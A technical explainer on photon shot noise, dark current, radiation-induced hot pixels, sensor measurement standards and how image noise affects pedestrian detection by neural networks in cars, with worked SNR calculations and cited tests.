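# Sensor noise and radiation damage in cameras used by safety-critical AI vision

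## How a camera makes an image and where errors enter

Cars, aircraft, spacecraft and inspection robots can feed camera images to a neural network, a program that has learned from example images to recognise objects. No camera measures light perfectly, because light arrives as a random number of photons, the electronics add errors, and cosmic rays and other radiation damage pixels over the years. These errors may only add some grain or a stray bright dot to a holiday photograph, but in a system that decides whether to brake, they can cause the network to miss a person or report one who is not there.

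Most of these errors matter more in low light, so a car approaching a pedestrian at night is a useful example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested three 2023 models in this situation on a track and published the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy in black clothes that crossed its path. On low beams with no road lighting, the Honda CR-V did not slow at all, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 30% on average, and the Subaru Forester stopped. With the crosswalk lit to 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends, the Honda slowed by 39% and the Mazda by 84%.

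Sensor noise would produce this pattern of better braking in more light. But when the researchers put retroreflective strips on the dummy's limbs, which reflect far more of the headlights' light back to the car than black cloth does, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed under any lighting. A shortage of photons therefore can't be the whole explanation, and IIHS could not say what was. The tests show that some production cars fail in this situation, but not that noise is the reason.

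Crash records have a similar gap. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that pedestrian crash rates were 27% lower for vehicles whose automatic emergency braking can detect pedestrians, but found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has since proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its braking standard. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), it cited tests in which systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light.

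### From the pedestrian to a number

Light from the headlamps reaches the black sweatshirt, which absorbs most of it. A little scatters back towards the car, and the lens focuses the tiny share that enters it onto the image sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of light-sensitive pixels. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists the ways each component of a car camera can fail. Lens failures include blur, dirt, condensation, flare and broken glass. These are not sensor noise, but dirt blocks light, and with less light every later error has a greater effect on the image.

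Silicon pixels cannot distinguish colours, so most colour cameras have a mosaic of filters over them. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. A pixel under a red filter records only red light and loses the rest, which is a drawback at night, when there is little light to record.

Inside the pixel, some of the photons free electrons from the silicon, and the pixel stores these photoelectrons as charge until the exposure ends. The first unavoidable error, photon shot noise, enters here. If the sleeve sends an average of 100 photons to a pixel per exposure, the actual count will typically differ from 100 by about 10, since the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If the road behind the sleeve averages 110, one pixel in one frame cannot separate the two. According to EMVA (2021), the camera-measurement standard of the European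 Machine Vision Association, shot noise follows from the basic laws of physics and is equal for all types of camera. The distribution of the noise also changes shape in low light. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, accept the bell curve as an approximation above roughly 1,000 photons but reject it for low light, so a test that adds bell-curve noise to daytime pictures imitates a night scene poorly.

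Heat also frees electrons, which build up in a pixel even without light. This is called dark current. The charge builds up faster in a hot camera, and more of it collects during a longer exposure. The camera can't distinguish these thermal electrons from photoelectrons. It can subtract their average number, but they arrive at random, so the actual number varies around that average. This variation is shot noise, and subtraction can't remove it.

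A single radiation particle that crosses a pixel during the exposure can also free enough electrons to leave a bright spot in one frame. This is a single-event effect, a term that also covers a particle upsetting the readout circuits so that part of the image fails. Some particles cause lasting harm by knocking silicon atoms out of place (displacement damage). The affected pixel may then have an abnormally high dark current, making it a "hot pixel". It looks too bright, especially at long exposure, high gain or high temperature, so night-time settings expose defects that daylight hides. Ionizing radiation also deposits energy across the whole chip over time, and this total ionizing dose raises dark current everywhere. The section on radiation damage covers the causes and rates.

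After the exposure, the sensor converts each pixel's charge to a voltage and amplifies it. Read noise is the random error added in turning charge into a number, and engineers state it in electrons so they can compare it with the signal. Konnik and Welsh use the term more broadly, for every error that does not depend on the light, including dark current. The narrower meaning is more practical because cooling a camera greatly reduces dark current but does much less to reduce amplifier noise. Part of the readout error comes from resetting the pixel to a reference voltage, because the result varies slightly each time. Many sensors therefore measure each pixel just after the reset and again after the charge arrives, then subtract the first value from the second. This technique, called correlated double sampling, also removes some of the constant offset between pixels.

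No two pixels have exactly the same sensitivity or dark current. In a CMOS sensor, which has amplifying transistors in each pixel, all the pixels in a column also share an amplifier, so a slightly mismatched one leaves a faint vertical stripe. Differences that stay the same from frame to frame are still commonly called fixed-pattern noise. EMVA considers that name misleading because the pattern doesn't vary with time, and prefers "nonuniformity".

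The last component on the chip is the analogue-to-digital converter, which rounds each voltage to the nearest of a limited number of steps (4,096 in a 12-bit converter). This rounding error, called quantization error, is usually small, but if the sleeve and the road differ by less than one step, the difference may be lost.

### From the number to the brakes

The raw numbers go to the image signal processor, or ISP, which may be a separate chip or software. It fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from the pixel's neighbours (demosaicing), then typically reduces noise, sharpens edges and compresses the result. These steps change the errors. A bright defect that covered one pixel can tint its neighbours after demosaicing, and noise reduction may also smooth away the faint edge of a dark sleeve. EMVA's measurement method for linear cameras assumes that each pixel's noise is independent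 of its neighbours' noise, so the standard excludes images that have already been demosaiced, denoised or sharpened. The noise described in a sensor's data sheet therefore differs from the noise in the images the neural network receives.

The relevant network here is an object detector. For each frame it outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The designers set a confidence threshold, and the car ignores boxes below it. A miss occurs when no box above the threshold matches a person in the road, and a false detection is a box that matches nothing real. A false detection can make a vehicle brake needlessly. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports that NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle ahead, in some instances to a complete stop in the travel lane.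 The complaints don't single out cameras, so they illustrate only the effects of a false activation.

Precision and recall summarise a detector's errors. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a set of test images contains ten pedestrians and the detector reports eight, six of them correctly, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but also produces more false detections.

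For cars in KITTI, a public collection of street images from Karlsruhe that researchers use to compare detectors, a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70%. Average precision combines precision and recall in one score. The tester sweeps the confidence threshold from strict to lenient, records the highest precision achievable at or above each of a series of recall levels (40 of them in KITTI, as Ceccarelli and Secci explain), and takes the mean. Averaging that score over all object classes gives mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects, reports false ones or places boxes badly.

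Mean average precision (mAP) is useful for comparing detectors but less suited to judging safety. It averages over many thresholds, while the car operates at one. It can also drop because the boxes fit slightly less tightly, even if the detector misses no more people than before. It gives a pedestrian 15 metres ahead no more weight than one on the far pavement.

A tracker next links the boxes from successive frames into a path, so that one bad frame need not determine whether the car brakes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Dealing With Noise In Image Sensors*, Isadore Katz of Siemens Digital Industries Software said that cameras capture about 30 frames per second and that an automatic braking system has about 120 milliseconds to respond. These are a vendor's round figures, but if they are right, a car at 25 mph moves about 37 cm per frame, and a tracker that waits for three good frames uses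 most of the available time. Finally, the planning software works out whether the paths of the car and the pedestrian will meet and decides whether to brake.

An article in Semiconductor Engineering describes noise as less of a problem for driver assistance than for consumer cameras, because driver assistance needs only a yes or a no, whereas a few wrong pixels can spoil a picture. That seems plausible for a well-lit car in the middle of the frame but much less obvious for a black sweatshirt near the limit of what the sensor can register, and the article offers no measurements. Andreas Suess of the sensor maker OmniVision is more careful in the same article. He advises engineers to study how sensitive their application's own quality measures are to noise before deciding how much to accept.

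### Which errors change, and which grow

A designer's options for handling an error depend on whether it changes from frame to frame and whether it grows over the sensor's life.

| Error | Changes from frame to frame? | Grows over the sensor's life? |
|---|---|---|
| Photon shot noise | Yes | No |
| Dark current, average level | No, at constant temperature and exposure | Yes, with radiation dose |
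| Shot noise of the dark current | Yes | Yes, along with the dark current |
| Read noise | Yes | Usually little |
| Quantization | Yes, as the signal varies | No |
| Fixed-pattern noise | No | Yes, as damage adds to the factory pattern |
| Hot pixels | No, at constant settings | Yes, in number |
| Random telegraph signal | Yes, in jumps | Yes, as damage creates more such pixels |
| Single-event bright spot | Yes, gone in the next frame | No |
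| Failed row or column | Usually not | Appears suddenly, then stays |

The random telegraph signal is a pixel whose dark current jumps between discrete levels, so that it appears to blink. It escapes both of the usual remedies, since it holds still too long to average out and then moves too far for a stored correction. (Konnik and Welsh describe a related effect in the amplifier transistors, where single charge carriers get trapped and released. It has almost the same name and a different origin.)

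A tracker can help with errors that change from frame to frame, since a pedestrian hidden by shot noise in one frame may be visible in the next. This help is limited in the dark because the low light persists even though the noise changes. If the pedestrian's sleeve reflects too few photons in one frame, it will probably reflect too few in the next, 33 milliseconds later, so misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

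Manufacturers use calibration to correct constant errors. They photograph a dark scene and an evenly lit one and store each pixel's deviation, which the ISP then corrects. In *Real-time Noise Source Estimation of a Camera System*, Wischow, Irmisch and colleagues (2024) leave constant errors out of their noise estimator because calibration usually deals with them. That is reasonable for a new camera, but a factory correction map doesn't include the hot pixels that radiation creates later. These errors stay in place but grow over time, and they go uncorrected unless someone updates the map. The estimator also flags noise that the camera's settings can't explain as a possible sign of damage.

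### Fault or performance limitation

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware faults, in which a component fails at an unpredictable time, from performance limitations, in which a working component can't do what the situation requires. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and ISO 21448 covers performance limitations. The section on road-vehicle standards explains how each standard uses the distinction.

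Shot noise is a limitation rather than a fault, because even a perfect sensor would have it. A designer can't repair it and can only collect more light, add other sensors, or have the car drive more slowly in the dark. A failed row is a fault, because the sensor used to deliver that row and no longer does. An analyst can classify noise as either, depending on where they look for it. Ceccarelli and Secci list noise as a failure of the ISP, which covers the case where its noise reduction stops working but not a night scene too dark for a working ISP to clean up.

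A slowly growing population of hot pixels doesn't fit neatly into either category, fault or performance limitation. Each hot pixel begins as a fault would, with permanent physical damage at an unpredictable moment. But a single hot pixel rarely matters, the ISP may well hide it, and there is no particular day when the camera stopped working. The sensor still delivers every frame, but its night images get somewhat worse each year. That looks like a performance limitation, except that the car did not have it when it left the factory. Ceccarelli and Secci's list does not settle the matter, since its only entry for defective pixels is the dead pixel, which appears as a black spot.

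The number of defective pixels on a sensor depends on how "defective" is defined. EMVA considers applications too different for a general definition, so its standard has manufacturers publish the distribution of pixel values, from which each user can set a threshold. The same chip might have a dozen hot pixels by one customer's criterion and several thousand by another's, and a higher temperature or a longer exposure would change both counts.

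## Calculating and measuring the noise in an image

Three numbers, all in electrons, give a first estimate of a pixel's noise: the average signal S that light frees during the exposure, the average dark charge D that heat adds, and the read noise r. They also give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the mean signal divided by the standard deviation of its noise. At an SNR of 1, the random error is typically as large as the signal.

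### Deriving the signal-to-noise ratio

Noise sources combine through their variances, a variance being the square of a standard deviation. Photoelectrons arrive at random and independently of one another, so their count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The shot noise of the signal therefore has a variance of S. Thermal electrons obey the same rule and contribute D, and the readout contributes r². Independent variances add, which gives:

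SNR = S / √(S + D + r²)

D appears only in the denominator because the camera subtracts the average dark charge, which leaves just its shot noise.

If a pixel imaging a dim patch of clothing has S = 20, D = 4 and r = 2, the variance is 20 + 4 + 2² = 28, the standard deviation is 5.3 electrons, and the SNR is 3.8. At S = 10,000, the same pixel has an SNR of about 100.

The formula treats every pixel as identical. In a single frame, though, a pixel that is slightly more sensitive than its neighbours looks just like one that happened to catch more photons. EMVA therefore also defines a total SNR with two fixed-pattern terms. One is the spread in the pixels' dark levels, d, in electrons. The other is the spread in their sensitivity, p, as a fraction of the signal:

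Total SNR = S / √(S + D + r² + d² + (pS)²)

An uncorrected 1% variation in sensitivity between pixels lowers the SNR at 10,000 electrons from 100 to 71, because it adds 100 electrons of noise, as much as the shot noise. EMVA gives 0.3 to 1% as typical for spatial variations, so 1% is at the poor end of that range. The table uses the same sensor, with d set to zero.

| Signal S (electrons) | Shot-noise variance | Dark and read variance | Variance from 1% sensitivity spread | SNR | Total SNR |
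|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.0004 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.04 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 8 | 1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 31 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 100 | 71 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 8 | 160,000 | 200 | 89 |

Below about 8 electrons, dark charge and read noise dominate, and the SNR rises almost in proportion to the light. From there up to 10,000 electrons, shot noise dominates, and doubling the SNR takes four times the light. Above 10,000 electrons, the spread in sensitivity between pixels dominates and keeps the total SNR below 100 however much light arrives. Calibration can remove most of that spread, so it helps a camera that inspects bright surfaces more than a low noise floor would. A night-driving camera benefits more from the low noise floor.

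No sensor design can remove shot noise at a given photon count. Suppose 40 photons reach the dim pixel and half of them free an electron, a quantum efficiency of 50%. Eliminating all dark charge and read noise would raise the SNR from 3.8 to 4.5. A sensor that also converted every photon would reach the limit of 6.3, the square root of 40, because the remaining variation is in the light itself. Noise-reduction software can appear to exceed this limit because it uses photons from neighbouring pixels or earlier frames, or guesses based on the scenes it was trained on, but it can blur or invent detail in the process.

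### Can the camera separate a pedestrian from the road?

Detecting a pedestrian requires contrast with the background, so the pedestrian's SNR alone isn't enough. Suppose pixels on the pedestrian average 20 electrons and pixels on the background average 16. The variance is 28 on the pedestrian and 24 on the background. The average variance, 26, gives a standard deviation of 5.1 electrons, so the difference of 4 electrons is 0.78 standard deviations. An observer who looked at one pixel and set a threshold halfway between the two levels would be wrong about 35% of the time.

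Adding up N pixels makes the difference N times larger but the random error only √N times larger, since errors in different pixels partly cancel. A pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 high covers 160 pixels and stands out by 0.78 × √160, or 9.9 standard deviations. At twice the distance, the same person covers 40 pixels and stands out by 5.0. With a halfway threshold, the observer would be wrong less than once in a million times at 160 pixels and about 0.6% of the time at 40.

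This assumes that each pixel still collects 20 electrons at twice the distance, which is roughly true under streetlights. Each pixel receives less light from each point on the clothing but covers more of the clothing, and the two effects cancel. Headlamp light, however, also spreads out on its way to the pedestrian, so at twice the distance roughly a quarter as much reaches them. The signals then fall to 5 and 4 electrons, and the 40-pixel pedestrian stands out by only 1.8 standard deviations.

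All these figures describe an ideal observer that knows the pedestrian's location and shape and the brightness of the background. Knowing the location is the most generous assumption, because a real detector has to search the whole image, and each place it checks is another chance of a false detection. If it checks 10,000 places and is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 frames (about every half minute at 30 frames per second), it needs a threshold about 5.2 standard deviations above the background. The 160-pixel pedestrian is well above this threshold, but the 40-pixel one, at 5.0 standard deviations, would be missed in roughly half of all frames.

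The observer must also estimate the background level. Doing so from an equal number of neighbouring pixels adds their noise to the measurement, which lowers the two results from 9.9 to 7.0 and from 5.0 to 3.5. Real roads and hedges also vary in brightness by far more than 4 electrons, and collecting more photons doesn't remove that variation.

Pooling pixels works only if their errors are independent. The model of dim images in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) includes row noise, an error that all pixels in a row share in a given frame. In the example, row noise of 1 electron would lower the 160-pixel result from 9.9 to 8.7, since there are only 20 rows to average over. The paper also describes black-level error, a mismatch between the sensor's true output in darkness and the value the software subtracts. Exposure time and temperature can cause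 it. A 1-electron error would shift every pixel by a quarter of the pedestrian's contrast, and averaging over more pixels wouldn't reduce it. Comparing the pedestrian with the road in the same frame would reduce it, because both shift together.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that the simple model of shot and read noise leaves out errors that matter in the dark. When they trained noise-reduction networks on simulated noise, adding row noise and quantization to that model gave better results, but false colours remained in dark areas, mainly because of black-level error. They studied noise removal in photographs, so their results don't show how large these errors are in a car camera.

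The ideal observer is therefore most useful for ruling cameras out. If it can't reliably find the pedestrian in a frame, a neural network working from that frame alone can't either. The next section covers experiments that measure how far real networks fall short of the ideal observer.

### What a designer can change, and what it costs

Twenty electrons is a realistic signal for a pixel imaging a pedestrian in dark clothing. If black cloth reflects 5% of the light at 20 lux, the level of the lit crosswalk in the IIHS tests, an f/2 lens puts about 0.06 lux on the sensor. If all the light is treated as green, EMVA's conversion formula gives about 23 photons in 10 milliseconds for a pixel 3 micrometres wide, a size used in current automotive sensors. At a quantum efficiency of 50%, the pixel would need about 17 milliseconds to collect 20 electrons. The estimate is rough because it ignores losses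 in the lens and the actual colour of the lamps.

Doubling the exposure time doubles both S and D and raises the SNR from 3.8 to 5.5, but it also increases motion blur. In 17 milliseconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 2.5 cm, less than a third of a pixel in the 8-by-20-pixel example. A turning car causes more blur. At 20 degrees per second, the image from a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view shifts about 7 pixels in that time, which smears an 8-pixel-wide person over nearly twice their width and weakens their contrast. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second also can't expose a frame for longer than 33 milliseconds.

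Widening the aperture from f/2 to f/1.4 doubles the light without adding motion blur. But the lens becomes larger and harder to make sharp at the edges, and less of the scene is in focus at once.

**Pixel size.** Smaller pixels look worse on a data sheet, but they make a pedestrian only modestly harder to detect. Halving the pixel's width leaves each pixel with a quarter of the light but puts four times as many pixels on the pedestrian, so the total light is unchanged. The total noise can still rise, because each extra pixel adds its own read noise. If read noise stays at 2 electrons per pixel and the dark charge shrinks with the pixel's area, the nearer pedestrian stands out by 8.2 standard deviations instead of 9.9. The loss is smaller if the smaller pixels have lower read noise, and the image has finer detail.

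Gain multiplies the signal and the noise already in it by the same factor, so it affects the SNR only through errors that enter after the amplifier, such as quantization. If a 12-bit converter spreads its 4,096 steps over 40,000 electrons, each step is almost 10 electrons wide and the rounding error has a variance of about 8. That is as much as the dark charge and read noise together, and it lowers the SNR of the dim patch from 3.8 to 3.3. Raising the gain eightfold makes the rounding error negligible, but the output then saturates at 5,000 electrons, so an oncoming headlamp or a lit sign loses its detail.

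Dark current roughly doubles for every 9 °C near room temperature and every 11 or 12 °C in a hot camera, according to the formula that Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, uses for silicon sensors. If D is 4 at 60 °C, it would be about 17 at 85 °C. The SNR would fall from 3.8 to 3.1, and the more distant pedestrian would stand out by 4.0 standard deviations instead of 5.0. The effect depends on the sensor. EMVA notes that many modern CMOS sensors no longer show a simple exponential rise, and the SNR curves of one 8.3-megapixel automotive sensor are almost the same at 60 and 80 °C. A sensor with plenty of margin when new may have less after years of radiation damage.

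**High dynamic range.** At night, a dark coat and a headlamp can appear in the same frame, and no single exposure suits both. Car cameras therefore commonly merge a long exposure for the dark areas with a short one for the bright areas, which is called high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging. However, SNR drops suddenly where one exposure takes over from the other.

Suppose a pixel fills at 40,000 electrons in the long exposure, giving an SNR of 200 if calibration has removed the fixed pattern. A slightly brighter patch has to be read from the short exposure. If that exposure is 100 times shorter, the pixel collects only 400 electrons and the SNR is 20. The SNR falls by the square root of the exposure ratio, so increasing the ratio to extend the range makes the drop larger. Engineers usually quote SNR in decibels (20 times its base-10 logarithm), so an SNR of 20 is 26 dB. For the 8.3-megapixel sensor,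 an exposure ratio of 100 gives 26 dB at the transition and a total range of 150 dB, or about 30 million to one. A 1.3-megapixel automotive sensor with 3-micrometre pixels has an SNR of at least 30 dB, or about 32, at every transition, even at high temperature.

These drops are in the brighter parts of the scene and wouldn't hide the pedestrian in the example. At an SNR of 20, a person 20% brighter than the background would stand out by about 4 standard deviations per pixel. An object with 2% contrast, such as a worn lane marking on pale concrete, would stand out by only 0.4. A moving edge can also appear twice, because the two exposures don't cover the same moment. Some sensors reduce this problem by extending the range with a single exposure, read at several gains inside the pixel.

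### Measuring a sensor

These calculations are only as accurate as the values of D, r, d and p used in them. The EMVA 1288 standard describes how to obtain these values. The tester needs dark frames, which are exposures with no light, and flat fields, which are exposures to uniform light. For flat fields, the tester usually removes the lens and places the sensor in front of an even, narrow-band light source. The standard recommends that the source's brightness vary by no more than 3% across the sensor. A calibrated photodiode measures how much light arrives.

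The tester takes two pictures at each of at least 50 light levels, from darkness to saturation, and two dark frames at each exposure time. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other cancels the fixed pattern, which is the same in both, and leaves only the noise that changes between frames. The difference contains the noise of two pictures, so half its variance is the noise variance of one picture. Two pictures are enough because the sensor has many pixels to average over. For a megapixel sensor, the uncertainty in the variance is about 0.14%.

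The measurements so far are in the converter's output steps, but the formula requires values in electrons. The photon transfer method finds the conversion from shot noise. If each electron adds K steps to the output, a signal of S electrons has a mean of KS steps and a shot-noise variance of K²S. Dividing the variance by the mean gives K. In practice, the tester plots variance against mean signal for all light levels up to 70% of saturation and fits a straight line. The line's slope is K, and its height at zero signal is the variance from dark and read noise.

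EMVA's simulated example camera has a K of 0.1. At 1,000 steps above the dark level, its shot noise has a variance of 100. Dividing 100 by 1,000 gives K, so the tester can calculate that 1,000 steps are 10,000 electrons without counting them. The noise in the dark is 3.0 steps, or 30 electrons. That is 15 times the read noise in the pedestrian example and would make the camera nearly useless for that scene.

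To measure dark current, the tester takes dark frames at six or more exposure times and finds how quickly the average level rises. If the camera subtracts that average automatically, the tester uses the growth in variance instead. To measure the fixed pattern, the tester averages a series of pictures, typically 100 to 500, until the changing noise is small enough to reveal the differences between pixels. Zeng adds a third kind of picture, the bias frame, which is a dark frame taken at the shortest possible exposure. It contains errors from the readout circuits but hardly any dark current, so comparing it with a normal dark frame separates the two.

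An EMVA 1288 data sheet gives quantum efficiency, gain, dark noise, dark current, saturation capacity, maximum SNR, dynamic range and both fixed-pattern spreads, with separate figures for rows and columns. It also gives the light level at which SNR equals 1. For the sensor in the pedestrian example, that would be 3.4 electrons, or about 7 photons.

The data sheet has some gaps for a safety engineer:

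- Measuring dark current at several temperatures is optional. The mandatory tests can all take place at room temperature, while a camera behind a windscreen in the sun gets much hotter.
- The standard doesn't yet cover how dark current differs from pixel to pixel, which is what makes a hot pixel hot.
- The manufacturer decides whether the figures describe a single camera, a typical one, a guaranteed minimum or a guarantee over the product's lifetime. A safety argument for a ten-year-old car would need the last of these.
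- The standard sets no pass limit for any figure.

HDR breaks the straight line that photon transfer relies on. When the camera merges two exposures, it multiplies the short one by the exposure ratio to match the long one. With a ratio of 100, that multiplies the signal by 100 but its variance by 10,000, so the slope of the plot becomes 100 times steeper at the transition. Fitting one line through both parts gives a meaningless K. EMVA has a separate document for cameras that are nonlinear or don't provide raw data, which doesn't use the photon transfer curve. EMVA's *Downloads* page lists both this document and the one for linear cameras as Release 4.0, in effect since June 2021.

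### The automotive standard, IEEE 2020-2024

Skorka, Ispasoiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors* that most automotive cameras run in high dynamic range (HDR) mode, whereas the older noise tests suit ordinary exposures. The researchers, who work for the sensor maker onsemi and the test-software company Imatest, adapted photon transfer to HDR sensors using the methods of a draft standard. The IEEE approved the standard as IEEE 2020-2024 in December 2024 and published it in March 2025.

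The standard covers seven topics, according to Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard*: noise, flare, validation of a camera's geometric calibration (though not the calibration itself), dynamic range, sharpness (as spatial frequency response), flicker and contrast. According to Skorka and Romanczyk's *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (2022), the noise part of the draft mostly builds on existing camera standards but changes the test conditions to suit cars. It allows for fisheye lenses, near-infrared light, a wider temperature range, scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, and the 16- to 32-bit numbers that HDR merging produces.

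The tester records raw video of test charts and calculates the dark signal, temporal noise, fixed-pattern noise, SNR curves and the photon transfer curve. These are largely the same quantities as in EMVA 1288, but they are more useful to a carmaker because they describe the camera in conditions closer to those on the road. IEEE 2020-2024 may take some time to come into routine use. Imatest helped to write the standard, but its *IEEE 2020-2024 Support* page lists only some of the noise metrics as available in its software, and notes that some tests of noise over time may need raw video, which the software doesn't handle.

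The scope that IEEE (2025) publishes does not suggest that the standard sets a maximum acceptable noise level. The scope covers metrics, test methods and a common basis for comparing carmakers and suppliers. The IEEE Standards Association likewise describes the purpose as consistent measurement and shared reference points across the industry. Imatest describes the standard as establishing requirements, but the seven topics it lists are things to measure, without thresholds. A supplier could therefore report a camera's noise as the standard prescribes and still sell a camera that is too noisy for night driving.

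The contrast part of the standard is more relevant to whether a detector can work. Image Engineering's *Image Quality Factors* explains that one metric, the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, compares the average contrast between two areas with the standard deviation of that contrast. This is nearly the same as the pedestrian calculation above, but with lit patches instead of a person and a road. Another metric, contrast transfer accuracy, measures how well a camera identifies and separates different contrasts, according to Image Engineering's *International Standards*. The company sells equipment for both tests and contributed to the standard, so its claim that the metrics directly reflect safety needs independent support.

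Both metrics share the ideal observer's main advantage, since the tester knows where the patches are and what they should look like. Neither definition involves a neural network. To turn a contrast figure into a limit, a carmaker would have to run its own detector on images with different amounts of noise and find the level at which the detector starts to miss people. It would have to repeat this after changing the ISP or retraining the network, because the same contrast figure could then correspond to a different miss rate.

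## How noise changes what a vision network reports

To estimate how often a detector will miss a pedestrian, an engineer needs to know how much noise changes the detector's confidence score for that person and how far the score can fall before the car's software discards the detection.

### From pixel noise to a lost detection

Most detectors compute a raw score for each candidate box and then convert it into a confidence between 0 and 1. The raw score can be any number. Under the usual conversion, a raw score of 0 becomes a confidence of 0.5 and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.88 has a margin, m, of 2.

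Let gᵢ be the score's sensitivity to pixel i, meaning the change in score per unit change in that pixel, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (full scale). A neural network isn't linear, but a straight line approximates it over a small range, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. If noise changes each pixel by nᵢ, the score changes by about Σ gᵢnᵢ. When the pixels' errors are independent, their variances add as they do in the SNR formula, but each is weighted by its squared sensitivity:

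s² = Σ gᵢ²σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise at pixel i, and s is the standard deviation of the score. Because the change in score is a sum over many pixels, it roughly follows a bell curve even if the individual errors don't. The car loses the detection when noise lowers the score by more than m, and the probability of that is:

P(miss) = Φ(−m/s)

Φ(z) is the chance that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If every pixel has the same noise σ, s is σ times the sensitivity norm, √(Σ gᵢ²). The table uses a margin of 2 and a sensitivity norm of 10, both chosen for illustration.

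| Noise σ, as a fraction of full scale | Score standard deviation s | m/s | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 16% |

The first doubling of the noise multiplies the chance of a miss by about 700, and the second by about 7. A detector can therefore seem unaffected by noise over a wide range and then get worse quickly. The decline is more gradual over a whole test set, because the detection margin varies from person to person. Small or distant people usually have the smallest margins and are missed first.

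Noise creates false detections in the same way. Suppose 1,000 patches of background in a frame each score 4 below the threshold. With s at 1, noise pushes one of them over the threshold about once every 30 frames. With s at 2, it pushes about 23 of them over per frame.

Most of the noise in an image has no effect on the score, because it moves the image in directions to which the network is insensitive. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with the small images of CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Noise of 0.1 per number typically moves the image a distance of 5.54 from the original. If a linear classifier gets 1% of such noisy copies wrong, the nearest image that it gets wrong is only 0.23 away. (In the table's example, the corresponding distance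 is m divided by the sensitivity norm, or 0.2.)

Ford and colleagues then tested whether real networks behave this way. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest misclassified image. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, although individual distances could be off by a factor of two. In one CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error in the predicted direction was 0.159 away, against a prediction of 0.081. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) also reports that a linear estimate closely fitted the measured error rates on handwritten digits.

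Both studies used classifiers, which name the object in a picture, and added Gaussian noise (random variation that follows a bell curve) of the same strength to every pixel. Neither tested a detector on dark streets. The formula is useful for understanding results and choosing tests, but it can't replace a measured miss rate.

### Where the approximation fails

A finished image can't contain values below zero, so noise that would push a black pixel below zero is clipped. This raises the pixel's average value by about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The shift is tiny for one pixel, but it has the same sign in all of them. Suppose an image has 1,000 black pixels with noise of σ = 0.1, and the network's score falls by 0.01 for each unit of increase in any of them. Clipping then lowers the score by 0.4 on average, while the random part has a standard deviation of only about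 0.02. Almost all of the error therefore comes from the slight brightening of dark areas, and averaging more frames won't remove it. Raw data mostly avoids this problem because the sensor adds a constant offset, the black level, which preserves the negative errors, but they are still lost if software clips the data after subtracting the offset.

In a network with nonlinear layers, sensitivities change as noise moves the image. The next term in the approximation shifts the average score by an amount proportional to σ². If noise of 0.1 lowers the average score by 0.5, noise of 0.2 lowers it by 2, which is the whole margin. This shift raises the chance of a miss from 2.3% to 6.7% at noise of 0.1, and from 16% to 50% at noise of 0.2.

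**Unfamiliar noise.** A network trained only on clean daytime pictures may treat speckle as texture, because its training examples contained no speckle. Its sensitivity to changes in a clean image doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to this noise. Two networks that are equally accurate in daylight can therefore perform very differently at night.

The formula also doesn't account for darkness reducing the margin. A black sweatshirt on an unlit road has less contrast than the same sweatshirt at noon, so its score would fall even with a noiseless camera. Adding noise to a bright picture doesn't reproduce this drop, because the picture keeps its daytime contrast.

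### What researchers have tested

In 2019, Liu, Lian and colleagues made an early attempt to link camera design to detection in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*. They generated about 5,000 synthetic city scenes, simulated the light reaching an automotive sensor, and trained a separate detector for each camera design. Their main measure was the distance at which average precision for cars fell to 0.5.

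Reducing the pixel width from 6 to 1.5 micrometres on a sensor of fixed size doubled that distance from 55 to 110 metres, because each car covered more pixels. However, all of these scenes were in daylight. Even the darkest, at 10 lux on the sensor, was more than 150 times brighter than the 0.06 lux estimated for the pedestrian in dark clothing.

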